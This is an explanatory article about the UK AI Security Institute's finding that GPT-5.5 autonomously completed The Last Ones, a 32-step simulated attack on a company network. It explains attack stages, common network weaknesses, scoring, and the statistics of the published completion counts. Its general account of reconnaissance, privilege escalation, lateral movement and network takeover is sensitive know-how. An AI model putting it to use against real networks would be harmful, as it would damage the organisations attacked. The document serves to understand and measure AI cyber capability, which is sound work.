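# GPT-5.5's completion of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network

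## What did the UK AI Security Institute report about GPT-5.5?

GPT-5.5 is a general-purpose AI model that the American company OpenAI released in April 2026. On 30 April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models, reported that GPT-5.5 had carried out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish without human help. The simulation, which AISI calls The Last Ones, has 32 steps. The network had no active defences, meaning that no person or software was watching for the intrusion and responding as it happened.

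GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the simulated attack, after Claude Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did so earlier in the same month. In its one-line summary of the report, AISI describes GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it has tested on cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 did not succeed every time (published counts range from one to three out of ten attempts), and it failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second AISI simulation of an attack on an industrial control system.

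AISI sees attack skills as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, not something developers have to train for directly, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Two models from two companies showed the skill in one month, which is fair evidence that it is not unique to Anthropic. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because AISI's tests measure what a model can do, not how its developer trained it. AISI also cautioned that its controlled capability tests do not necessarily reflect what an ordinary customer can get from the product, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes.

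### April 2026 in order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Within about two weeks, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reported that the model was the first to solve The Last Ones from start to finish. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

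On 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Its short passage on AISI's testing includes the main result, which is that GPT-5.5 had solved a 32-step simulation of an attack on a corporate network. OpenAI did not name the simulation. AISI published its own account a week later.

That account came on Thursday 30 April. The programmer Simon Willison linked to it on his blog the same day and noted that anyone could use GPT-5.5, while Mythos Preview was not generally available (Willison, 2026). Axios reported that Anthropic had given around 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI had put strict limits on the public versions of its models and reserved less restricted ones for vetted defenders. Much of the press coverage appeared in May, so the finding is sometimes dated to that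 month.

In July, AISI described the two April models as responsible for some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. The description appears in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares freely downloadable models with those that companies keep on their own servers. By December 2026, two newer OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardened company network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

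### The institute and its early access

AISI is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the team focuses on serious AI risks with security implications, including cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI reports on its website that it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

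The institute (AISI) tests many models before their developers release them, so that governments can prepare for new abilities before people with bad intentions can try to use them. In an account of its first year, published in November 2024, AISI wrote that its evaluations give governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". It added that it never certifies or endorses a model as safe, and that it cannot publish every result because some of the material is sensitive. Its report on GPT-5.5 should therefore be read as a measurement of what the model can do.

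AISI depends on the companies for access to their models. OpenAI said in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. One was representative of the version about to launch, and the other refused fewer requests involving cyber-attacks. Testers need the second kind because they can't learn whether a model could finish an attack if it refuses to start one. The lower refusal rate is also one reason the results may differ from what a customer would see.

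Checkpoints also matter because two of them can have the same product name and perform differently, so a test result strictly applies to the checkpoint tested and only loosely to the product. After its April report, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was a later version of the same model and not a separate one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported stronger results for the newer checkpoint, including the first completion of Cooling Tower.

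The voluntary arrangement has come under strain since the GPT-5.5 tests. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to let the US government test new models before sharing them with AISI, and that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to a letter from the institute's director to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

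### How a language model acts on a computer

GPT-5.5 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can describe an attack but cannot carry one out. To act, it needs additional software called a scaffold. The scaffold passes the model's output to a tool, such as a program that runs commands on a computer, and returns the result as text. The model uses that text to produce its next action. This cycle repeats, often many hundreds of times, until the model achieves its goal or reaches the testers' limit.

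A model working in this way is an agent, which AISI defines in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, as an AI system that completes multi-step tasks for its users as well as answering questions. An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as on the model. When AISI improved the scaffold of one leading model, including its instructions and its access to tools, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

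Language models process text in fragments called tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Long attempts use many tokens because each command, each result and the model's own reasoning add to the total. Testers set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may process in one attempt. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks. It calculated that an attempt of that length with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, cost roughly $85 at advertised prices. The budget also affects results, because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through an attack gets the same score as one that could go no further.

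### Isolated tasks and cyber ranges

AISI measures hacking ability in two ways, and its report on GPT-5.5 contains results from both.

The older kind of test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security exercise in which the solver must find a hidden string of text, the "flag". Each task tests a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code or finding a flaw in encryption. AISI had 95 of these tasks at the time, at four difficulty levels. The lowest suits someone with some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the highest, the expert level, usually requires more than ten years of experience. GPT-5.5's average success rate on the expert tasks was 71.4 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder.

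The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or measuring attacks without touching real systems. A range contains several computers and the services that run on them, with weaknesses spread across the network. The model has to work out which weaknesses matter and in what order to use them. An end-to-end completion means that the model reaches the final objective in a single attempt without human help.

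| | Capture-the-flag task | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One self-contained exercise | A simulated network of several computers |
| What the solver must do | Find a hidden string | Work through a sequence of steps to a final objective |
| What it mainly measures | A particular skill | Planning and persistence as well as skill |

Models that do well on isolated tasks can still fail at realistic attacks with several stages. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, but at the end of that year it found that leading models still struggled with these longer attacks. On one range with nine flags, models were getting better at the easiest of the first three flags but seldom reached the other two. GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, solved expert-level tasks about half the time but, according to OpenAI, did not complete The Last Ones. This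 is why GPT-5.5's completion of that range drew more attention than its small lead on the isolated tasks.

### An attack as a chain of steps

For example, suppose an intruder controls the reception computer at an estate agency and wants the client database. The receptionist has no access to that database, so the intruder cannot simply open it.

The intruder first finds out what is on the network, including the other computers, a shared file store, the accounts department and the database itself. Next the intruder needs credentials, the usernames and passwords that prove a user's identity to a system. An early login may not open the database but may open a computer in the accounts department. The intruder moves there, looks around again, and finds parts of the network that couldn't be reached from the reception desk. After several rounds, the intruder may find a login belonging to someone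 who is allowed to read the client records.

Each stage depends on the one before, so an intruder who never finds the login for the accounts department cannot try the later stages, however good he might have been at them. He must also remember what he finds and judge what matters, because a detail from the first hour may become useful only in the tenth, and much of the rest leads nowhere. AISI makes the same point about real attacks, which can involve dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks.

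If a model had a 95 per cent chance of passing each of 32 steps, with only one try at each, it would have about a 19 per cent chance of passing them all (0.95 to the power of 32). At 99 per cent per step, the chance would be about 72 per cent. Actual attempts do not follow this formula, since steps differ in difficulty and an agent can usually go back and try something else. But it explains why a model can be good at nearly every step and still rarely reach the end, and why a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that never finishes into one that sometimes does.

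The intruder in the example started with access to the computer at the reception desk. Security specialists call this first foothold initial access, and in a real attack somebody has to obtain it, for example by deceiving an employee. AISI's ranges begin after that point. GPT-5.5 started The Last Ones with a connection to the company's network but no credentials, and it had to find everything else itself.

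## What does The Last Ones simulate, and how is an attempt scored?

The Last Ones simulates the part of a network attack that follows the break-in, and it ends when the model controls the whole network. The attack has 32 steps and involves about 20 computers (hosts) in four subnets. These figures appear in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an evaluation of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

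A subnet is a section of a network with its own block of addresses. Companies often put a firewall between subnets so that, for example, a computer in the sales department cannot freely contact the payroll servers. Such a division would explain why the intruder at the estate agency could not reach the whole network from the reception desk.

A company with twenty hosts would be small. AISI calls the target a "small, weakly defended network" in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

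### Why AISI wanted its own ranges

In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk he gave while working on the institute's cyber tests, Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) described what capture-the-flag tasks lack. Most run only on Linux, while company networks also depend on Windows. They usually have a handful of machines that can all contact one another, so a solver can quickly map the whole exercise. They also contain few false leads. Ghanem thought the slow, dull work of exploring a network was one of the most useful things to measure, because an AI agent might get stuck doing it, but few people would enter a competition to do it.

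Ready-made cyber ranges did not suit AISI either. Many train human staff, and they tend to limit what the player can do in order to teach one lesson. Software can generate other ranges by combining weaknesses from a list, but Ghanem said this makes it hard to give the network a coherent story. In a real company, a document on one computer might describe how another part of the network fits together, and a designer has to plan that kind of clue with the whole network in mind.

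AISI's solution was to run many virtual machines (software imitations of complete computers) on its own powerful servers. This let it mix operating systems, arrange the network as it liked and install out-of-date software without putting anyone at risk. Ghanem gave the talk more than a year before the GPT-5.5 result and described plans for AISI's ranges in general. He wanted realistic monitoring tools, for instance, but The Last Ones has none.

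### SpecterOps and the planted route

SpecterOps, an American security company that carries out simulated attacks for clients, helped AISI design and build the ranges for the institute's research on multi-step attacks. AISI thanks the company for its expertise in a statement on SpecterOps' product page, *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, but discusses the ranges together and does not separate SpecterOps' work on The Last Ones from its own.

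SpecterOps advertises its scenarios as a collection of attack routes that its staff have used successfully against real clients. This suggests that the individual techniques are realistic. It is weaker evidence that the networks are typical, because the collection leaves out companies where the attacks failed. SpecterOps also sells these ranges, so it has a commercial interest in their reputation for realism. The same page says that current AI models struggle with long attack chains, which is no longer a safe assumption after the completions of 2026.

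Like every SpecterOps scenario, The Last Ones has at least one known way to complete it. Its designers placed weaknesses that form a route from the starting point to the final objective. The model does not receive a description of this route.

A planted route makes the test easier to interpret, because AISI knows that the attack was possible even if a model fails. The designers can also number the steps in advance and measure how far each attempt got. But the planted route makes the test less realistic, because an intruder in a real network has no guarantee that any route exists and may spend days on a target that cannot be reached. AISI later removed this guarantee in Zero Energy, its hardened range. Help Net Security reports that SpecterOps also helped build that range.

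### From reconnaissance to takeover

The simulation follows a kill chain, the ordered stages of an attack. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* lists the stages of The Last Ones as initial reconnaissance, privilege escalation, lateral movement and full network takeover.

Reconnaissance means finding out which computers respond, what services they offer and which might be worth more attention. The model has no login at this point, so it can learn only what is visible to any machine connected to the network.

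Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than one started with. An ordinary employee might be able to open shared documents but not install software or read a colleague's files. An intruder who obtains an administrator's rights on the same computer can do both, and can often find information there that helps them break into the next computer.

Lateral movement is the step from one computer to another, like the intruder's move from the reception desk to the accounts department in the estate agency example. It usually leads back to reconnaissance, so in an actual attempt the model repeats the same kinds of work several times in different parts of the network instead of going through the list of stages once.

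The attack route ends with a takeover of the network. Most company networks have a few administrative accounts that can change settings and permissions on almost every machine. An intruder who controls those accounts effectively controls the network, including computers they never attacked individually.

AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, which show roughly what a model had accomplished when it stopped. The first is initial reconnaissance and the ninth is full network takeover, according to the description of AISI's results chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

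### The weaknesses in the network

OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.5 that three kinds of weakness are common in production systems (those that organisations use for everyday work): unpatched software, misconfigurations and reused credentials. It gives no figures for how common they are.

Software is unpatched when its maker has published a fix for a flaw and the user has not installed it. Installing a patch can mean restarting a machine that people are using, and a careful company first checks that the patch will not break other programs. Companies also lose track of old machines, and some systems are so old that their makers no longer publish patches. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old systems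 that they cannot patch or monitor properly.

A misconfiguration is a setting that allows more than its owner intended, though the software itself may have no flaw. An employee might open a shared folder to the whole company for one project and forget to restrict it again, or give a program full access because working out the exact permissions would take an afternoon. These mistakes are hard to spot because each setting can look reasonable on its own.

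AISI found an example in its own cloud computing system, where a chain of five independent steps would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. An AI model discovered the chain for less than £150 in token costs. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they had seen it, but they judged that a routine review would probably have missed it. Companies with less security expertise than AISI could presumably have similar weaknesses.

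Credential reuse means that the same password, or another form of login, works in more than one place. Employees reuse passwords because they cannot remember dozens of them. IT staff do it too. They may set up 50 laptops from one template, which gives them all the same administrator password. Programs also need logins to communicate with one another, and people hesitate to change these in case something stops working. A reused password can let an intruder who controls one computer take control of several.

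The Last Ones contains ordinary weaknesses arranged to guarantee a path to full control of the network. Each kind of weakness may be common, but a company could have old software on one server, a careless setting on another and a few shared passwords without these forming such a path.

### Steps, milestones and completions

A capture-the-flag task is normally scored as pass or fail. In a long attack, a model that failed at the last of 32 steps would then get the same result as one that failed at the first. Ghanem described two ways to get more information from an attempt: dividing the task into predetermined milestones, and having automatic graders read the record of the agent's actions to identify where it got stuck.

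AISI publishes how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones a model completes. It also counts end-to-end completions, in which the model reaches step 32. Models now normally get ten attempts, each with the same token budget.

AISI plots the average number of steps completed across all attempts against the number of tokens the model has used. Where the curve is flat, extra tokens are no longer helping. A shaded band shows the lowest and highest results at each point.

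The curve shows where a model stalls but not why. GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model released in June 2026, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stopped advancing. AISI cautions that a model may stall because it lacks the technical skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. A better scaffold might fix the second problem, so the cause matters when predicting what the model could do for other users.

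The shaded band shows the range of results AISI observed, not a margin of error, and it can only stay the same or widen as the number of attempts grows. This affects comparisons with older models, which did not all get ten full attempts. In the chart AISI published in April, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex had only five attempts each at the full token budget. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had ten attempts each, but with a tenth of the budget.

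A model is also more likely to be listed as having completed the range if it gets more attempts. A model with a 10 per cent chance of completing the attack on each attempt has about a 41 per cent chance of completing it at least once in five attempts, and about a 65 per cent chance in ten. A model with no completions in five attempts may therefore be as capable as one with a single completion in ten.

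OpenAI scores its own cyber ranges differently. It runs each of 15 scenarios 16 times and records a pass if the model succeeds at least once. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15, or 93 per cent. Under that rule, a model would get the same mark whether it completed The Last Ones once or every time. The 93 per cent is a share of scenarios, so it isn't comparable with AISI's count of successful attempts.

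### Why averages and completions can disagree

The average number of steps and the number of completions can put two models in opposite orders. The models in this table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts | Three reach step 32, seven stop at step 8 | Five reach step 26, five stop at step 22 |
| Average steps completed | 15.2 | 24 |
| Lowest to highest result | 8 to 32 | 22 to 26 |
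| End-to-end completions | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Model B gets much further on average, but only Model A ever finishes. Model A perhaps has trouble with something at step 9 and does well whenever it gets past it. Model B reliably completes most of the steps, then reaches one it cannot complete.

Completions are the better measure of whether a model can carry out the whole attack, especially if an attacker could try repeatedly. The average is more useful for following progress over time, because every attempt contributes to it and one lucky success changes it less.

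The published results show a milder version of this disagreement. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model, reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged only one step fewer, 16, in AISI's April results, but did not complete the attack in any attempt.

A high average can also include weak attempts. In the same April results, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts and finished three of them. Those three account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's overall average.

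Neither measure accounts for difficulty. Step counts weight all 32 steps equally, although one might take an expert ten minutes and another half a day. A model that has completed 16 steps may therefore have done much less than half the work.

### The 20-hour estimate

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. AISI used the words "we estimate" in both its April and July accounts, and neither account mentions a timed attempt by a person. Press coverage often repeats the figure as though someone had measured it.

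AISI has explained more about the human times for its isolated tasks. It timed experts on over a third of these tasks and used expert judgement to estimate the rest. AISI acknowledges that these estimates could be too high or too low, and that other experts might have been faster or slower than those it timed. It has only a few human timings for its six longest isolated tasks, which take eight to 12 hours. The Last Ones is longer than any of them, and nothing suggests that the estimate of its human time is more precise.

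It is also unclear how much of AISI's 20 hours is for exploring dead ends. An expert who already knew the route could presumably finish sooner than one who, like the model, had to find it.

Readers may also see a figure of about 14 hours for the same attack. The 20-hour figure dates from April at the latest. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a short notice of a joint article with the NCSC, mentions research AISI had already shared on realistic attack scenarios, but gives no time for the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* dates the joint article to 30 March. AISI's later accounts give 20 hours without mentioning a revision. The difference would hardly change what a completion means, since both figures amount to around two working days.

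The estimate of human effort is a poor guide to how hard the attack is for an AI model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. For example, a model can read a long configuration file in seconds but may lose track of a detail that a person would remember. AISI leaves its ranges out when it calculates how fast AI cyber abilities are growing, because in May it had only two.

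### Cooling Tower, the companion range

Cooling Tower, the other of those two ranges, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and turbines. Specialists call the equipment and its computers operational technology, to distinguish them from an office's information technology. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives power plants and factories as examples of places that use operational technology.

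The range adds a control system as a target. Interfering with one can change what a machine does, whereas taking over an office network gives an intruder access to information and accounts. Testers could not tell from a hidden string whether the agent had affected the control hardware. Ghanem said that a range of this kind might imitate part of that hardware so that they could check.

The number of steps doesn't show which attack is harder, because it depends on how the designers divided each attack. Models completed The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, before the seven-step attack.

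Cooling Tower also contains ordinary office technology, which the intruder has to get through before reaching the industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck there, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. OpenAI does not say at which step GPT-5.5 stopped.

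## How often did GPT-5.5 succeed, and why are there three published counts?

OpenAI and AISI have published three different counts of how many times GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in ten attempts. OpenAI reported one success, and AISI later reported two and then three. Neither organisation explains the change in these accounts. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 10 per cent success rate from a 30 per cent one, so the differences matter less than they seem to. On all three counts, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack at least once but failed in most of its attempts.

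### From one completion to three

OpenAI reported one success in its system card of 23 April. AISI had two checkpoints, the launch version and one with fewer refusals, and OpenAI did not state which was used to attack the range. According to OpenAI, experts at AISI's American counterpart tested the launch versions and switched to the other checkpoint when they met refusals. AISI may have combined the two in a similar way, or used only one.

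AISI's report of 30 April raised the count to two. The Decoder and Axios both give this figure and call the model GPT-5.5 without naming a checkpoint. The Decoder says the model's final objective is a protected database.

In its May update, which Help Net Security covered on 14 May, AISI reported three completions in ten attempts. It again called the model GPT-5.5 without giving a version. In the same passage, AISI said its new results for Mythos Preview came from a newer checkpoint. The lack of a similar remark about GPT-5.5 is only weak evidence that its checkpoint hadn't changed.

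At the end of May, the web version of OpenAI's system card still gave the original figure of one success in ten attempts, so people can quote different counts and each cite an official source.

Ars Technica swapped the April counts for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. As quoted in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), it gave GPT-5.5 three completions and Mythos Preview two. This was not an early report of AISI's May result, since Slashdot's readers were already discussing it on 1 May.

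### Was the May model GPT-5.5-Cyber?

The Decoder called the model GPT-5.5-Cyber in both its caption and its image description for AISI's May chart of progress on The Last Ones. AISI's caption doesn't name any models, and AISI's text mentions only GPT-5.5. The Decoder may have taken the name from the chart's labels, or it may have confused the two names, since the same article also discusses European access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

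GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of the model for vetted security professionals. The dates would fit, since Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) covered the release on 7 May, after AISI's April report and a week before Help Net Security's article on the May update. But Axios reported that OpenAI would still block these users from some tasks, including credential theft. The Last Ones requires the model to steal credentials, so AISI would presumably have needed a copy without that restriction.

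Even if the label is correct, it does not fully explain the higher count. OpenAI describes the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber as trained mainly to be more permissive on security tasks, not as significantly more capable. A more permissive model could complete more attempts if refusals had stopped some earlier ones. But AISI already had a checkpoint with fewer refusals in April, and nobody has reported that refusals caused any of the failures.

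### Possible reasons for the change

Chance alone could explain why the three counts differ. AISI may have run ten new attempts each time, and the model's results would vary between sets even if its ability stayed the same.

AISI may instead have tested different versions of GPT-5.5. This has caused confusion with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that people had compared GPT-5.5 with two checkpoints that were both called Mythos Preview. The early one was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the later one was much stronger, so some people who disagreed about which company was ahead were talking about different models.

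AISI might also have changed the test set-up, for example by improving the scaffold or letting the model reason for longer before each action. A larger token budget is an unlikely explanation, because the limit was 100 million tokens per attempt in all three accounts.

AISI might also have corrected its results. For instance, it could have replaced an attempt spoiled by a technical fault, or reread the records and found that the model had got further than the graders thought.

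GPT-5.5's score on the isolated expert-level tasks also rose between the system card and AISI's April report, from 66.7 to 71.4 per cent. It ranked second among the models AISI had tested in the card and first in the report a week later. GPT-5.4's score was 52.4 per cent in both. If AISI had changed the tasks or the scoring for every model, GPT-5.4's score would probably have changed too. New attempts or a different checkpoint of GPT-5.5 are therefore somewhat more likely than a general change in method to explain the April rise in the count. The scores don't indicate which of those two is more likely, and they have no bearing on the rise from two to three in May.

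### How far GPT-5.5 got on average

In April, GPT-5.5 completed an average of about 22 of the 32 steps when it could use the full token budget. This figure is approximate because it comes from The Decoder's description of AISI's chart.

The two successful attempts account for 64 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the eight failed attempts must have averaged between 19 and 20. That is more than halfway through the attack, though some may have stopped much earlier and others a few steps from the end.

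GPT-5.5 did far better on long tasks that were self-contained. With a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, it solved five of AISI's six longest such tasks on every attempt, and without the limit it also solved the sixth every time. The time an expert would need therefore doesn't explain the failures on The Last Ones very well, although that attack is longer still. The difficulty more plausibly comes from having to find a route across several computers.

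Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found a similar gap between what GPT-5.5 could do sometimes and what it could do reliably. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 solved seven of Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 26 per cent. GPT-5.4 solved five, with an average of 9 per cent.

### The failure on Cooling Tower

GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system. Epoch AI lists zero completions in ten attempts. The Decoder reports that the model got stuck in the office IT systems that come before the control system, as the first version of Mythos Preview had done.

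GPT-5.5 sometimes got through the whole company network in The Last Ones, but it got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower. The Cooling Tower failure is therefore poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, but better evidence that success on one office network does not carry over reliably to another.

Zero successes in ten attempts could also be bad luck. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail all ten about 11 per cent of the time.

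### What ten attempts can show

The success rate in a test is an estimate of the rate testers would find if they could repeat the test indefinitely under the same conditions. The two can differ by chance. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, so getting four heads would not be good evidence that the coin was biased.

A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For two completions in ten attempts, that range is about 3 to 56 per cent. At the lower end, a model would complete two or more attempts only 2.5 per cent of the time. At the upper end, it would complete two or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this an exact interval because it uses the probability of each possible count instead of an approximation that works badly for small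 samples.

The table gives this interval for each count. The last column shows how often a model with a fixed 20 per cent success rate would produce that count.

| Published | Completions | 95 per cent interval for the success rate | Chance of this count at a true rate of 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 30 April | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56 per cent | 30 per cent |
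| May | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent | 20 per cent |

The intervals overlap almost entirely. An unchanged model could easily have produced any of the three counts, so the rise from one to three is not good evidence that GPT-5.5 improved between April and May.

Adding the three counts together is valid only if AISI ran three separate sets of attempts with the same model and set-up. The total would then be six completions in 30 attempts, which would narrow the interval to between 8 and 39 per cent. If some attempts appear in more than one count, the total would include them more than once.

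More attempts would narrow the interval. Twenty completions in 100 attempts, for example, would give about 13 to 29 per cent. The interval would still cover only chance variation on this network. It would not show how often GPT-5.5 would succeed against another company's network, where the weaknesses and the route between them would be different.

OpenAI gave a margin of about 16 percentage points either way for GPT-5.5's score on the expert tasks, but none for the count on the range. AISI gave no margin for its count of three either, though it warned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure.

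### Two of ten against three of ten

In April, GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten. A difference of one success doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was slightly behind, though some readers took it that way.

If both models had the same 25 per cent chance of success, one would still, by chance, finish with more completions than the other in about 79 per cent of such comparisons.

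The gap would have to be much larger to be convincing. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of results, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a model would need eight completions in ten attempts to differ clearly from a model with two, and seven would fall just short.

The April result does not show that the models were equally good either, because the intervals are so wide that one model could have been several times as reliable as the other. Other tests are more useful for comparing them. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and concluded that the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which are ways to take advantage of known flaws.

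### What a 20 per cent success rate means for repeated attempts

An attacker may be able to try more than once, which would raise the chance of at least one success above 20 per cent. If five independent attempts each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.8 to the power of five, or about 33 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 67 per cent.

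This calculation depends on the success rate, which is uncertain. If the rate is 30 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one completion in five attempts is about 83 per cent. Across the interval for two completions in ten, the chance ranges from 12 to 98 per cent. The data support the general point that repetition helps a great deal, but not the precise figure of 67 per cent.

The calculation assumes that every attempt starts afresh and that a failure has no consequences. Both assumptions are reasonable for a simulation without active defences. But a company's security team might respond to a failed attempt by blocking the intruder before the next one.

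It also assumes that the 20 per cent applies to the network under attack. An average across many targets would not work in the same way, because some may be easy for the model and others out of its reach. On the expert tasks, for example, OpenAI's system card reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7 per cent of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved more than 99 per cent of them at least once in five attempts, but it solved 90.5 per cent. A few tasks seem to have been so hard for it that trying again made little difference.

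### How reliable must each step be?

The overall success rate can also give a rough idea of GPT-5.5's reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, and an attempt ended at the first failure, an overall rate of 20 per cent would require about 95 per cent success at each step.

The same calculation gives a success rate of about 93 per cent per step for an overall rate of 10 per cent, and about 96 per cent per step for an overall rate of 30 per cent. Under these assumptions, raising the success rate at each step by about three percentage points would be enough to triple the number of completions.

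A constant success rate per step is too simple an assumption, and GPT-5.5's average progress is one reason to doubt it. A model that succeeded at each step 95 per cent of the time and stopped at its first failure would complete between 15 and 16 steps on average, but GPT-5.5 averaged about 22. To average 22 under the same assumptions, it would have needed a success rate of nearly 98 per cent per step, and it would then have completed the whole attack in four or five of ten attempts instead of two. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck, but the mismatch suggests that most of the early steps were easy for GPT-5.5 and that more of its attempts failed at harder steps later.

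The steps also affect one another. A login the model finds early may help with several later steps, and a detail it overlooks may hinder it more than once. A failed action doesn't necessarily end the attempt. All the steps share one token budget, so a model that uses too many tokens on the early steps has fewer left for the rest.

These complications matter for predicting progress. Suppose GPT-5.5 had a 99 per cent chance of success at each of 30 steps and a 52 per cent chance at each of the remaining two. Its overall success rate would again be about 20 per cent. If a later version became 99 per cent reliable at one of the two hard steps, the overall rate would rise to about 38 per cent. But if all 32 steps were equally difficult, improving one step from 95 to 99 per cent would raise the overall rate only from 20 to 21 per cent. Readers cannot tell these two cases apart from the number of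 completions alone, so AISI would have to publish where each attempt stopped.

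## Which other models have completed the same simulation?

By July 2026, four publicly released closed models, including GPT-5.5, had completed The Last Ones. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers it learned in training) private, so people can use the model only through services the developer controls. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to offer it for download, had also completed the attack once.

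The table compares results under the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A dash marks an average that AISI plotted on a chart but did not state.

| Model | Developer | Published in 2026 | Average steps (of 32) | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | April | – | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | April | – | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
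| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | Anthropic | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April and May | about 22 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Anthropic | May | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | July | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | not named | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Before April, Claude Opus 4.6 had come closest to completing the simulation. GPT-5.3-Codex never completed it, but it made only five attempts, so this is weak evidence that it can't. GPT-5.4 failed ten times, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

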